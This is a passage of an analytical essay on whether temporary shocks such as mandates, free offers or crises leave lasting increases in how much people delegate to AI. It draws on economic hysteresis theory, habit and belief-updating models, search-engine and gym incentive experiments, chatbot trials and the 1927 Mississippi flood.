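# Hysteresis in human delegation to AI after temporary shocks

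## What lasting effects of a temporary push would look like

Hysteresis in delegation to AI is a change in how much work people hand to AI systems that remains after its temporary cause has gone. For example, managers might order office staff to use an AI assistant for all first drafts and data checks, then drop the order after three months. Half a year later, the staff might still hand the assistant far more work than they did before the order. This alone would not show that the order had a lasting effect. Staff in offices that never had such an order may also use AI more by then because the systems have improved, and some people may not have changed back yet. Showing a lasting effect requires knowing what the same staff would have done without the order, and whether the difference persists once they have had time to return to their old ways.

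Lasting effects matter because managers and governments often hastily adopt a push meant to last a few months, without intending to decide who does the work for years afterwards. They also matter for safety, because people who check an AI's work need skills they mostly maintain by doing similar work themselves.

### Delegation and the shocks that raise it

Delegation here means letting an AI system do a task, or accepting its answer as the decision, with little or no independent work by the person. An employee delegates if she pastes a parental leave application into a chatbot and sends off its ruling, but not if she asks it for the rules, reads them and decides the case herself. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, similarly require that a person adopt an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with limited checking, limited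 comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation. They add that most existing studies measure intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and seldom observe reliance in consequential decisions. Such measures could mislead in the office case, because staff may keep opening the program every day after the order lapses but do the drafting themselves again.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) separates capability (what a person can do), reliance (the person's pattern of dependence on AI) and realised delegation (how much work the person hands over). A rule directly changes only realised delegation. Capability and reliance shift in response, so the same rule can produce different behaviour later.

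A temporary shock is an outside change that alters how attractive or necessary AI use is, and then ends. Four kinds come up repeatedly:

- a mandate, where an employer or public body requires people to use AI;
- a free offer, where a vendor or government removes the price for a time;
- a loss of human services, where the colleague, clinic or helpline that people used to turn to is no longer there;
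- a crisis, where a sudden load of urgent work leaves no time for the usual way of doing it.

Some temporary shocks are easier to learn from than others. A mandate applies to people whether or not they want to use AI, whereas people choose whether to take up a free offer, and those who do were probably keener on AI to begin with. A human service that disappears may never fully return, in which case the shock has not ended and hysteresis isn't needed to explain continued AI use. A crisis usually changes budgets, staffing and working hours at the same time, and it may affect everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group.

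Researchers can run the same test in reverse after a temporary AI ban or an outage, by measuring whether people use the AI less once it returns than they did before.

### A word from magnetism

The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined "hysteresis" in the nineteenth century for the persistent effects of briefly exposing iron-bearing metals to a magnetic field (Isaac, *Hysteresis*, 1994). *Hysteresis and Economics* (Cross, Grinfeld and Lamba, 2009) describes the relevant feature, which engineers call remanence. When an input changes and then returns to its original value, the output does not return with it. Restoring the output takes a further push in the opposite direction.

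A basic building block of hysteresis models is a switch with two thresholds. It turns on when the input rises to the upper threshold and turns off only when the input falls to the lower one. Between the two, its position depends on which threshold the input touched last. Suppose an office takes up AI only if it saves each person two hours a week, and gives it up only if the saving drops below half an hour. At a saving of one hour, the office may or may not be using AI, depending on its history. A push too weak to reach the upper threshold has no lasting effect, so the failure of a small push is poor evidence about what a large one would do.

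Economists took up the word "hysteresis" in the 1980s, mainly for unemployment and trade. British unemployment peaked at 3.3 per cent between 1945 and 1970, but it was above 12 per cent by the time Blanchard and Summers published *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (1986). Standard theory held that unemployment should drift back to a natural rate, and it had not. Blanchard and Summers proposed that employed "insiders" bargain over wages with their own jobs in mind. A recession shrinks the group of insiders, and those who remain have no reason to bargain for the people who lost their jobs, so employment stays low after the recession ends.

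In the trade case, the steep rise of the dollar from 1980 to 1985 drew foreign firms into the American market. Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, argued that many would stay when the dollar fell back because they had already sunk the cost of entering.

### Slow adjustment and path dependence

Baldwin and Krugman also used a thought experiment to distinguish hysteresis from slow adjustment. The exchange rate rises far enough to bring a foreign firm into the market, then returns to its original level and stays there forever. If imports were only slow to adjust, they would eventually fall back to their original level. In the model, they stay higher permanently.

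Real data cover a limited period, which makes a permanent effect hard to distinguish from one that fades slowly. Blanchard and Summers acknowledged this in a footnote. Strictly, they wrote, unemployment shows hysteresis when it depends on its own past values with coefficients that sum to 1, so that a shock never fades, but they used the word more loosely, for sums close to 1. Their estimate for Britain, from about a century of data, was 0.93 from one year to the next. At that value, half of a shock has faded after nine and a half years and almost all of it after fifty, which counts as slow adjustment under the definition used here. But the standard error was 0.04, so the estimate could not rule out a value of 1. Since a century of unemployment data could not settle the question, a few weeks of follow-up after an AI mandate will not settle it either.

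*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI. In its theoretical model, skill that has fallen below a threshold keeps falling even after AI use returns to its initial level. Battu calls this "structural hysteresis, not merely slow adjustment". More time does not help in this case, and recovery requires a new intervention, such as retraining.

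Path dependence is a wider idea than hysteresis. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, uses the term wherever economic outcomes depend partly on earlier outcomes and not only on present conditions. His example is the railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which George Stephenson carried over from the coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that if each technology improves as more people adopt it, random early events can decide which one wins. Path dependence therefore doesn't require a temporary outside cause, as hysteresis does. An office that uses one vendor's assistant because its first IT manager happened to have an account there shows path dependence. If the office uses AI heavily only because of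 a three-month order that management has since withdrawn, that is hysteresis.

Researchers define hysteresis in different ways. *Various Concepts of Hysteresis Applied in Economics* (Göcke, 2002) distinguishes several types and ties "genuine" hysteresis in a single firm or person to sunk adjustment costs. The definition here also includes effects caused by habit or lost skill, but it requires that the temporary push has ended and that the behaviour is not returning to its earlier level.

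Hysteresis can also occur without anything having gone wrong. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose critique Puffert reports, argued that an apparently inferior standard may be the most efficient one available once the cost of replacing it is counted. Similarly, staff who keep delegating after an order ends may have learned that the AI does the job well. Measuring persistence alone doesn't show whether they continue for that reason or out of bad habit.

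### The rising trend

Lasting effects are hard to measure mainly because AI keeps improving, so people delegate more each year even without a push. If we compare pushed people with their own past, we mistakenly attribute that whole increase to the push. A made-up example, with figures given as shares of tasks delegated, shows how large the error can be.

| | Before the push | During the push | After the push |
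|---|---|---|---|
| Unpushed users | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Pushed users | 20% | 80% | 54% |
| Gap | 0 points | 45 points | 9 points |

Someone who looks only at the pushed users sees a rise from 20 to 54 per cent and reports a lasting effect of 34 points. The unpushed users rose by 25 points over the same period, however, so the true lasting effect is 9. Dividing the gap after the push by the gap during it gives the persistence share:

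persistence share = (54 − 45) / (80 − 35) = 9/45 = 20%

One fifth of the push's effect remains after it ends. Without the comparison group, the same calculation would give 34/60, or 57 per cent, nearly three times the correct figure.

The comparison group also solves a problem with the definition of hysteresis, which assumes that conditions have returned to what they were before the push. With AI they never do, because the system available afterward is better. Researchers can instead test whether two groups that have access to the same AI on the same day, and differ only in their history, behave differently.

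The persistence share describes only one moment. If the gap in the example halved every month once the push ended, it would be 9 points after about ten weeks and under 1 point after six months. A researcher who measured only at ten weeks would mistake a fading effect for a lasting one. The gap can also close because the unpushed users catch up. If they climb to 54 per cent a year later while the pushed users stay at the same level, the persistence share drops to zero although nobody has gone back to the old way of working. In that case, the push only brought forward a change that was coming anyway. Researchers should therefore always report both groups' levels alongside the share.

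*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a temporary push in the reverse direction and ran into several of these difficulties. It randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, using a browser extension to block 36 services. Two weeks after the break ended, the fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. Among the 326 participants who shared their usage records, the fourteen-day group had spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over two weeks than before the study, but this change was not significantly different from the one-day group's. The self-reports alone would suggest that the break had a lasting effect. The records do not establish one, but given the smaller sample and short follow-up,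 they do not rule it out either.

Zhao and colleagues give a further reason for working in this direction, which is that it gets harder to study what happens when someone starts using AI as non-users become scarce. This also affects any study of a push towards AI, because most people in the group that isn't pushed will use AI too.

### What a good study would need

The ideal study randomly assigns people, preferably in whole teams, since colleagues copy one another. Some teams get a push strong enough to open a wide gap in delegation, while the others carry on as they were. Then the push ends completely. Both groups must have the same licences, targets and instructions afterwards, or else apparent persistence may be due to remnants of the push. The researchers keep measuring delegation at intervals for a year or more, until the gap has closed or stopped shrinking.

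They also need to measure use and unaided skill separately. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) suggests measuring delegation by the fraction of tasks people hand over, and skill by their results on independent or randomised probe tasks. Randomising the probes matters because people who choose their own tasks tend to keep the ones they are still good at. Time spent with AI is a weak substitute for either measure. In the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the later decline in unaided work was concentrated among participants who had used the AI to get direct solutions rather than only hints or clarifications. Participants chose how to use the AI, so part of the difference may reflect who they were, but a record of minutes alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

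Battu proposes what may be the most direct test of whether the history of AI assistance matters. Researchers would bring groups to the same final level of assistance by different routes, then check whether the groups still differ on unfamiliar tasks. If they do, the researchers would offer targeted retraining to some participants, chosen at random. If the retraining closes the gap, lost skill is the likely cause.

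Existing work falls well short of this. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) probably has the longest follow-up. It returned to the participants of a five-week experiment from 2024, in which 89 people had to use an AI platform for at least ten minutes a day in social and emotional scenarios and 60 carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of them answered a survey, and the two groups showed no detectable difference in attitudes to AI, dependence on it or problematic use. That is some evidence against a lasting effect on attitudes. But ten minutes a day is a mild push, the comparison group was also free to use AI, and the follow-up did not compare how much the two groups used AI, which is the quantity at issue here.

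If a well-run study found a lasting gap, at least three mechanisms could explain it. People may have formed a habit of turning to the AI, or a better opinion of it, while they had to use it. The office may have spent money it cannot recover, or dismissed the staff who used to do the work, so that going back now costs more than staying. Or the staff may have lost skill through lack of practice, perhaps past the point where it would recover without help, making the AI look better by comparison than it did before the push.

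## Habits, beliefs and defaults in the people who were pushed

A persistence share counts people the same way whether they keep delegating out of habit, because their beliefs changed, or because of a default setting. Suppose three members of the office staff still have the AI assistant write their first drafts months after the order to do so has lapsed. Anna clicks the assistant's button without thinking whenever she opens a document. Beth had assumed that the assistant wrote badly, found during the order that it wrote well, and now uses it on purpose. Carl would rather write his own drafts, but during the order somebody set his word processor to open with an AI draft, and he has never looked for the setting.

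Researchers could tell these reasons apart by observing how each person responds to later events. Anna's habit should weaken if a long holiday breaks the routine. Beth's corrected belief should survive the holiday but perhaps not a run of bad drafts. Carl's default could survive both, but would end when someone made him choose. Habit and belief are the hardest to separate, because anyone who has worked with a tool for three months has both got used to it and learned how good it is.

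Whether the lasting change is a problem also depends on the reason for it. Beth is probably better off than she was before the order, but Carl gains nothing from a setting he dislikes and has forgotten about.

### How fast a habit fades

Economists often represent habit as a stock that use builds up and disuse runs down. A simple version has two equations:

use this week = a + b × habit stock

next week's habit stock = (1 − d) × habit stock + d × use this week

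Here a is the number of tasks a person would delegate each week with no habit, b is the strength of the habit, and d is how quickly the stock responds to new use. With d = 0.2, next week's stock is 80 per cent old stock and 20 per cent this week's use, so it is an average of past use that gives more weight to recent weeks. With b = 0.5, each extra task in the stock adds half a task to current use. A push raises a for as long as it lasts.

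After the push ends, a pushed and an unpushed person have the same a again and differ only in their habit stocks. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that this difference is multiplied each week by 1 − d + d × b, which is 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The remaining effect of the push therefore falls by 10 per cent a week and halves in about 6.6 weeks.

For example, a worker with a = 10 normally delegates 20 tasks a week (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20). A twelve-week mandate directly adds 10 tasks a week. By the final week, habit is adding almost 7 more, so the worker delegates about 17 more tasks a week than an unpushed colleague.

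| Time after the mandate | Extra tasks a week | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 7.2 | 43% |
| 4 weeks later | 4.7 | 28% |
| 13 weeks later | 1.8 | 11% |
| 26 weeks later | 0.5 | 3% |

The worker in this model starts returning to 20 tasks a week on the first day, and habit only slows the return. Because the effect eventually fades, this is slow adjustment, not hysteresis. A stronger habit slows the return further. With b = 0.9, the effect takes about 34 weeks to halve, so more than half of the initial remainder would still remain at a six-month follow-up.

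At b = 1 the effect would never fade, and above 1 it would grow without limit, which is impossible for a person with a finite number of tasks. Lasting change from habit therefore needs feedback that is strong in one range and weak elsewhere. Suppose that staff delegate 5 tasks a week while their habit stock is below 15 and 25 tasks once it is above 15, perhaps because they then stop keeping the notes and templates that made it easy to write drafts themselves. Their stock starts at 5, and an order then makes them delegate 25 tasks a week. With d = 0.2, the stock reaches 14.8 after three weeks, and if the order ends then, it falls back to 5. A fourth week under the order brings it to 16.8, and it keeps rising to 25 after the order ends.

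The two kinds of habit could look much the same for a month or two after a push. Varying the length of the push would help distinguish them. In the linear model, each extra week of the push adds slightly less to the habit that remains afterwards than the week before did, whereas with a threshold, one particular week adds almost all of it.

### Paying people to try Bing

A corrected belief can last even if habit strength has no threshold. People who underrate a product do not use it, so they never discover their mistake, and one enforced trial may correct their belief permanently. Those who overrate it should learn otherwise by using it, provided its faults are visible. Temporary pushes are therefore most likely to have a lasting effect on people who were wrongly pessimistic.

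Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this with search engines. They recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, 96 per cent of whom did most of their searching on Google. A browser extension recorded each participant's searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group, whose choices stayed stable, or to one of three groups that each received a different push.

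Participants in the active-choice group had to choose a default search engine and got detailed help setting it. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing, so hardly anyone was using Google just because changing the setting was too much trouble.

The switch-bonus group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for fourteen days. At the end they had to make the same unpaid choice as the active-choice group. Of the Google users offered $10, 58 per cent switched, and 33 per cent of those stayed with Bing after the payment ended. People who accept $10 to leave Google probably liked it less to begin with, so the fairer comparison counts everyone who received the offer. By that count, about 19 per cent chose Bing after a paid trial, compared with 1.2 per cent who chose it without one.

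Inattention cannot explain that difference, because nobody in the switch-bonus group could stay on Bing by forgetting to change back. The remaining explanations are belief and habit. Using Bing raised people's ratings of its quality by 0.6 standard deviations. Among participants who actively decided to keep it, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got accustomed to it. Many must have given both answers, and "accustomed" could mean that they had formed a habit or just that they had learned where things are on the page. Allcott and colleagues attribute the whole effect to learning, either about Bing's quality or about how to use it.

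Trying Google made a negligible difference to the choices of participants who started out on Bing. If two weeks of repetition were enough to create a strong habit, it should have done so for Google as well as for Bing. The result therefore favours learning over habit, since Bing users presumably already knew what Google was like. But this evidence is not strong, because Bing users made up at most a few per cent of the sample.

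To study inattention, Allcott and colleagues offered the default-change group $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and afterwards sent no instructions or reminders. In this group, 81 per cent accepted. Among those who complied, Bing's share fell from 100 per cent to 66 per cent after one week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. When asked why they had stayed, 38 per cent of the remaining Bing users said that they preferred it, and 42 per cent said that they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to do so.

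Bing lost a third of these users in the first week, but after the second week its share fell by only about 4 per cent a week on average. This does not fit the habit model, in which the weekly rate of decline is constant. A mix of people would produce this pattern if some switched back at once and others either liked Bing or had stopped paying attention. Two months of data cannot show where the decline would end.

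Similarly, in the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to the data, the cost of switching is close to zero but 34 per cent of users are persistently inattentive. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would need a payment of $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after two weeks of experience with it. This 21-cent drop could change so many people's choices because many were close to indifferent between the two search engines. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31 per cent, though even $25 raised it only to 74 per cent.

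Users' near-indifference between Google and Bing limits how far the result applies to AI. The two search engines do the same job with the same effort, whereas handing a draft to an AI changes how a person spends the morning. People probably have stronger preferences about delegating, so a small correction to their beliefs would change fewer decisions. But their beliefs about AI may also be less accurate, since someone who last tried a chatbot two years ago knows much less about the current ones than most Google users know about Bing.

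The same model suggests how an employer might end a mandate. In one simulation, Allcott and colleagues made Bing the default on all browsers. Its share rose by 39 percentage points, but the average user lost the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would stay with a search engine they strongly disliked. In another, Bing was the default at first, but users later had to choose a search engine. Google's share then fell by 15 percentage points, and users were on average no worse off. An employer could likewise end an AI mandate by making each person choose whether to keep the assistant switched on. The employer would then learn how many people would keep it, like Beth, and how many would turn it off, like Carl.

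### The London Underground strike and the gym experiments

A strike in February 2014 closed some London Underground stations for two days and left others open. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) used travel-card records to compare commuters who could not make their usual journey with those who could, in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*. About 5 per cent of the affected commuters kept using a new route after the strike. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground's schematic map distorts distances most, which suggests that the map had misled people about the quickest way to work.

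Corrected belief is by far the best explanation here. Commuters choose a route each morning, so no forgotten setting could have kept them on a new one. Habit would have led them back to the old route, which many had used for years, since two days on a new route would shift the stock in the model above by less than a tenth. The study therefore shows that a very short interruption can have some lasting effect when it gives people information they would not have looked for. The effect can be modest, since most commuters went back, presumably because their old route was better. The travel-card records stop within weeks of the strike, but someone who has found a quicker route has no obvious reason to give it up later.

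Experiments that pay people to exercise come closer to isolating habit, because most gym members know roughly what a visit involves and nobody visits a gym by default. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid students to go to the gym eight times in a month and found that they still went more often than a control group after the payments ended. The whole increase came from people who had not gone regularly before. A month of visits may also have corrected a wrong belief they held about exercise, so even this experiment doesn't completely isolate habit.

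Later experiments found weaker lasting effects. Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, also found that students went more often after a month of payments, but much of the increase disappeared over the winter break. This is what one would expect of a habit, since the break interrupted the routine without giving students a reason to change their opinion of the gym. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015), in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, found only small lasting effects from a four-week payment scheme at a large American company. Workers who could afterwards stake their own money on continuing to exercise did change their behaviour in the long run, but this option was in effect a second push.

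*Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test, which compared 54 four-week programmes encouraging exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. While they ran, 45 per cent of the programmes significantly raised weekly gym visits, but only 8 per cent had a measurable effect afterwards. Some of the others may have had lasting effects too small to detect even in a sample of this size, but four weeks of encouragement evidently did not turn many people into regular gym-goers.

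The habit of delegating to AI probably survives better than the gym habit did. Going to the gym takes effort, and each gap makes it harder to go back. Delegating a task saves effort, so a lapsed user needs no willpower to start again. But participants in the gym experiments were paid to do something most of them already wanted to do more of, and staff under an AI mandate may not want to use AI more.

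### Assigned conversations with chatbots

The most comparable experiments with AI concern companionship and emotional support, not office work. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play the *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, earned bonuses for regular use and did the task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

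Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers asked whether participants had kept using the chatbot or playing the games. In the chatbot group, 14 of the 65 respondents (22 per cent) had continued, compared with 40 of 65 (62 per cent) in the games group. Some of them had soon stopped. Only 6 people in the chatbot group (9 per cent) said they were still using Replika, while 26 in the games group (40 per cent) were still playing.

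Both groups had practised for the same number of days, with similar rewards and reminders, so they should have continued at similar rates if repetition were the main reason people keep going. What people got out of the activity seems to have mattered much more. The persistence share for chatbot use can't be calculated from these figures, because they don't show how many people who never had the assignment were using Replika by then. Some of the games group may also have played those games before the study, which would inflate their 62 per cent. Because people had to open an app each day to continue, a forgotten setting can't explain their continued use, but the trial doesn't show how much of it was due to habit and how much to liking the activity.

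Replika is also a companion app, and chatting with a companion isn't delegation in the sense used here, because the user doesn't hand the AI a task or decision. An assistant that saves people an hour a day would presumably keep more of its users.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-week experiment whose participants Suh, Hadley and Saha traced a year later. The researchers sent reminders to people in the assigned-use group, checked about a tenth of the participants each week and contacted those who had fallen behind. By the end, the assigned users reported more attachment to the AI and found it more empathetic. But neither group reported greater dependence on it, so the follow-up could not test whether a difference in dependence between the groups would last.

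The follow-up survey could only have detected an effect that emerged later. Average dependence, on a scale from 5 to 20, was 7.1 among the assigned users and 6.6 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suh and colleagues also reported no remaining effect on people's motives for using AI or on what they used it for. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the survey would probably have missed any difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. The 35 people who did not return were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental-health condition, so the follow-up may also have lost some of those most prone to a lasting change.

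One result from the follow-up suggests why the assignment had so little lasting effect. People's motivation to use AI before the experiment correlated at 0.73 with their motivation fourteen months later, so five weeks of assigned conversation did little to change who was more or less keen.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an imposed trial of AI changes beliefs. In two of its experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The main analysis covers 944 people. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation of this kind, against 45.5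 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

Most of the gap of almost 25 points after five minutes came from people who talked to a human and then wanted the AI less. At the start, 69.6 per cent of participants in one experiment and 63.2 per cent in the other already preferred the AI, and talking to it left the overall preference roughly unchanged. The results therefore show that people move towards whatever they have just tried, which in this case mainly shifted preferences towards humans.

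The result for people who wanted a human but got the AI is closer to the effect of a mandate. They were more likely to choose AI next time than people who wanted a human and got one. Their rating of the AI's emotional support also rose to where the ratings of people who favored the AI had started. These are changes in belief, because the researchers measured the ratings before and after, and five minutes is too short to form a habit. But part of the contrast comes from disappointment among people who asked for a human and got one. They rated the support as worse than they had expected, perhaps because the human was an untrained stranger.

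Shi and colleagues point out that participants made their second choice immediately, so it may reflect only how fresh the experience was. In a further study, which used data from OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. As with the word games, the content of the activity mattered more than the number of days. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it measured how far the push had moved people but not how much of that change lasted once they were free to stop.

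### When trying AI puts people off

Trying a tool can also lower a person's opinion of it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people through thirty decisions each, in which they either accepted a simulated AI's answer or acted on their own. The tasks were grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and the AI had a fixed accuracy in each. Whether participants delegated depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was.

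These beliefs moved in the right direction, but at only about half the rate implied by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from evidence. For example, someone might initially believe that an AI is right half the time, as firmly as if she had seen it answer ten questions. She then sees it answer nine out of ten correctly. Her estimate should rise to (5 + 9) / (10 + 10), or 70 per cent, but at half the rate it would reach only 60. A short push may therefore change people's opinion of an AI much less than the evidence they have seen warrants.

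Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When people finished one task with a belief 10 points higher, they started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy differed between the two. An order that covers only first drafts could therefore change how readily staff hand over data checks, for better or worse.

Visible mistakes can have a much larger effect. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their earnings to forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including errors, chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Biswas and colleagues note that this fall in trust is larger than Bayes' rule would justify, which seems to conflict with their own finding that people revise their beliefs too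 slowly. The two results may be compatible, since seeing a first error could end an expectation of near-perfection, while beliefs could change slowly once a person has settled into repeated use.

Noticing lower quality doesn't always make people leave. For some of the people paid to use Bing, Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of its search results. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, which is compatible with no effect or a fall of up to 9 points. People may well react more strongly to an AI error that reaches a client, because it does more harm than a poor search result, which wastes a few seconds of scrolling.

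If people who were pushed react by giving up AI, their avoidance can last because people who have stopped using a tool do not see it improve. Unjustified pessimism about Bing lasted for the same reason. A mandate to use a weak system could therefore leave staff delegating less than colleagues who first used a better one a year later. In the made-up office figures, where the gap during the push was 45 points, if the pushed users ended at 38 per cent and the unpushed at 45, the persistence share would be −7/45, or about −16 per cent. It might take a later push, or an obvious improvement in the system, to bring the pushed users back.

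Enthusiasm can also fade without a push. WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises a six-wave study that followed more than 1,000 Americans over ten months. Their willingness to delegate to AI declined, most clearly for personally meaningful tasks, but stayed fairly stable for professional writing. The summary gives no figures for the size of the decline. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* very likely describes the same panel, which ran from late 2024 to mid-2025. That panel shrank from 1,007 participants in the first wave to 434 in the sixth, so the trend could partly reflect who stayed.

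Nobody pushed these participants to use AI, so the study cannot show whether habit, belief or default leads people to continue using it after a push. It does suggest that the trend among people who were not pushed may not always be upward. Where that trend is downward, comparing pushed staff only with their own past would understate the lasting effect of a mandate. However, willingness to use AI can differ from actual use, since people may grow warier of AI in principle while handing it more of their work.

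All of this assumes that people notice when the AI is wrong. Participants in the experiments on errors learned how well the system had done, but an office worker who reads a fluent report with one false figure gets no such feedback. After a mandate, staff may therefore think well of the AI partly because nobody caught its mistakes, and more experience will not correct that belief. The problem gets worse if they have meanwhile lost some of the unaided skill needed to catch those mistakes.

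## Costs of switching back for firms and markets

A firm might keep using AI even if all its staff wanted to stop delegating, because switching back would cost too much. It may have cut the jobs of the people who used to do the work, or spent money it can't recover on installing the AI. Its customers and suppliers may also have arranged their own work around the AI. Such costs can keep a whole firm or market delegating after a temporary shock ends, and they don't fade with disuse as a habit does.

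### Two thresholds and a staff shortage

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it. Baldwin and Krugman used the same reasoning to explain why foreign exporters might stay in America after the dollar fell. This reasoning also explains why a firm might have the two thresholds described earlier, with the cost of adopting AI setting the upper one and the cost of switching back setting the lower one.

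In a made-up example, a firm discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, so a permanent saving of $1 a year is worth $10 today. An AI system would save it $40,000 a year compared with employing people, a saving worth $400,000 today. Adopting the system would cost $450,000, so the firm declines.

Then a staff shortage, which everyone expects to last one year, raises that year's saving to $150,000, because the firm would otherwise pay for overtime and agency workers. The extra $110,000 arrives over the year, so it is worth about $105,000 at the start. This raises the system's value to about $505,000. The firm adopts the system and closes the vacant posts.

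When the shortage ends, the saving drops back to $40,000 a year, the level at which the firm had turned the system down. But the firm cannot recover the $450,000 it has already spent. Returning to human staff would cost another $600,000 for recruitment and training, which at 10 per cent is equivalent to $60,000 a year. Switching back would therefore pay only if the AI left the firm more than $60,000 a year worse off than employing people would.

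For lasting changes in the saving, then, the firm adopts above $45,000 a year and returns below minus $60,000. The cost of adopting also determines which firms a one-year shortage can move:

| Cost of adopting | Before the shortage | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Uses AI | Uses AI | Uses AI |
| $450,000 | Employs people | Adopts AI | Keeps AI |
| $1 million | Employs people | Employs people | Employs people |

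The shortage permanently changes the behavior only of firms with an adoption cost between $400,000 and about $505,000. It would have to last almost eight years to make adoption worthwhile for the firm with a $1 million cost.

At first, the firm would keep the AI system even if returning were free, because the system still saves it $40,000 a year. The $600,000 cost of return matters later, if the AI begins to lose money or the system needs replacing. Suppose that after some years the firm must spend another $450,000 to renew the system, which is $50,000 more than the future savings are worth. The firm would return if it could do so for free, but it renews the system because returning would cost $600,000.

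Firms that switched because of the shortage have no reason to switch back soon after it ends. The persistence share in this model is therefore 100 per cent after both a month and two years, whereas in the simple habit model it shrinks every week. But firms that missed the shortage will also switch once the yearly saving passes $45,000, only an eighth more than it is now.

### Why uncertainty widens the range

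These figures assume that the firm knows what the AI will save in every future year. Dixit's model drops that assumption, which widens the gap between the two thresholds. In his model, a firm outside the market has the option to enter later, and a firm inside it has the option to leave later, each at a cost. Acting now uses up the option, so the firm waits for a larger gain before it moves in either direction.

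Suppose the AI would save $46,000 a year, just above the $45,000 threshold. Waiting a year forgoes that $46,000 but saves $45,000 in interest on the adoption cost, for a net cost of $1,000. In return, the firm finds out whether prices or performance change before it commits $450,000. The same applies to switching back. If the AI loses $61,000 a year, keeping it another year costs a net $1,000, and a better model might arrive in the meantime and spare the firm the $600,000 cost of switching back.

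*Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) describes firms that behave this way, investing only when prices are well above their long-run average cost and staying in business through long periods of operating losses. Dixit's numerical solutions in the earlier article produced significant hysteresis even with small sunk costs.

It is currently very hard to forecast what an AI system will be able to do, or how much it will cost, in three years. This uncertainty should make firms slow to replace people with AI and equally slow to reverse the decision. A temporary shock is therefore less likely to make a firm switch to AI, but a firm that does switch is more likely to keep using AI after the shock ends.

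A firm's decision to adopt AI also depends on how long it expects the shock to last. In Dixit's model, prices follow a random walk, so the best forecast of next year's price is today's, and a firm treats any jump as lasting. The firm in the example knew that the shortage would end after a year. If it had believed that the $150,000 saving would continue indefinitely, it would have valued the system at $1.5 million and adopted it even at a cost of $1 million. Managers who overestimate how long a crisis will last can lock their firms into far more AI than the crisis justified.

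### The 1927 Mississippi flood

The American South offers a well-measured case of a sudden loss of farm workers leading to lasting mechanisation. In 1927 the lower Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Cotton planters there depended on low-paid Black labourers and sharecroppers. Local white planters in effect controlled the refugee camps, where many Black residents faced forced labour, and beatings if they tried to leave. Many Black families displaced by the flood moved on to Chicago and other northern cities.

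*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) follows 163 counties in four states from 1900 to 1970. It compares counties in the same state that had similar starting values but differed in how much of their land flooded. Between 1920 and 1930 the Black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it was still lower in 1970. White newcomers roughly offset the population loss, but the planters had lost their cheapest labour.

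The value of farm machinery in flooded counties had recovered by 1930. By 1940 it was substantially higher than in the comparison counties, and the gap kept growing until 1970. Counties near other large southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed no similar change after 1927, so being near a river does not explain the result.

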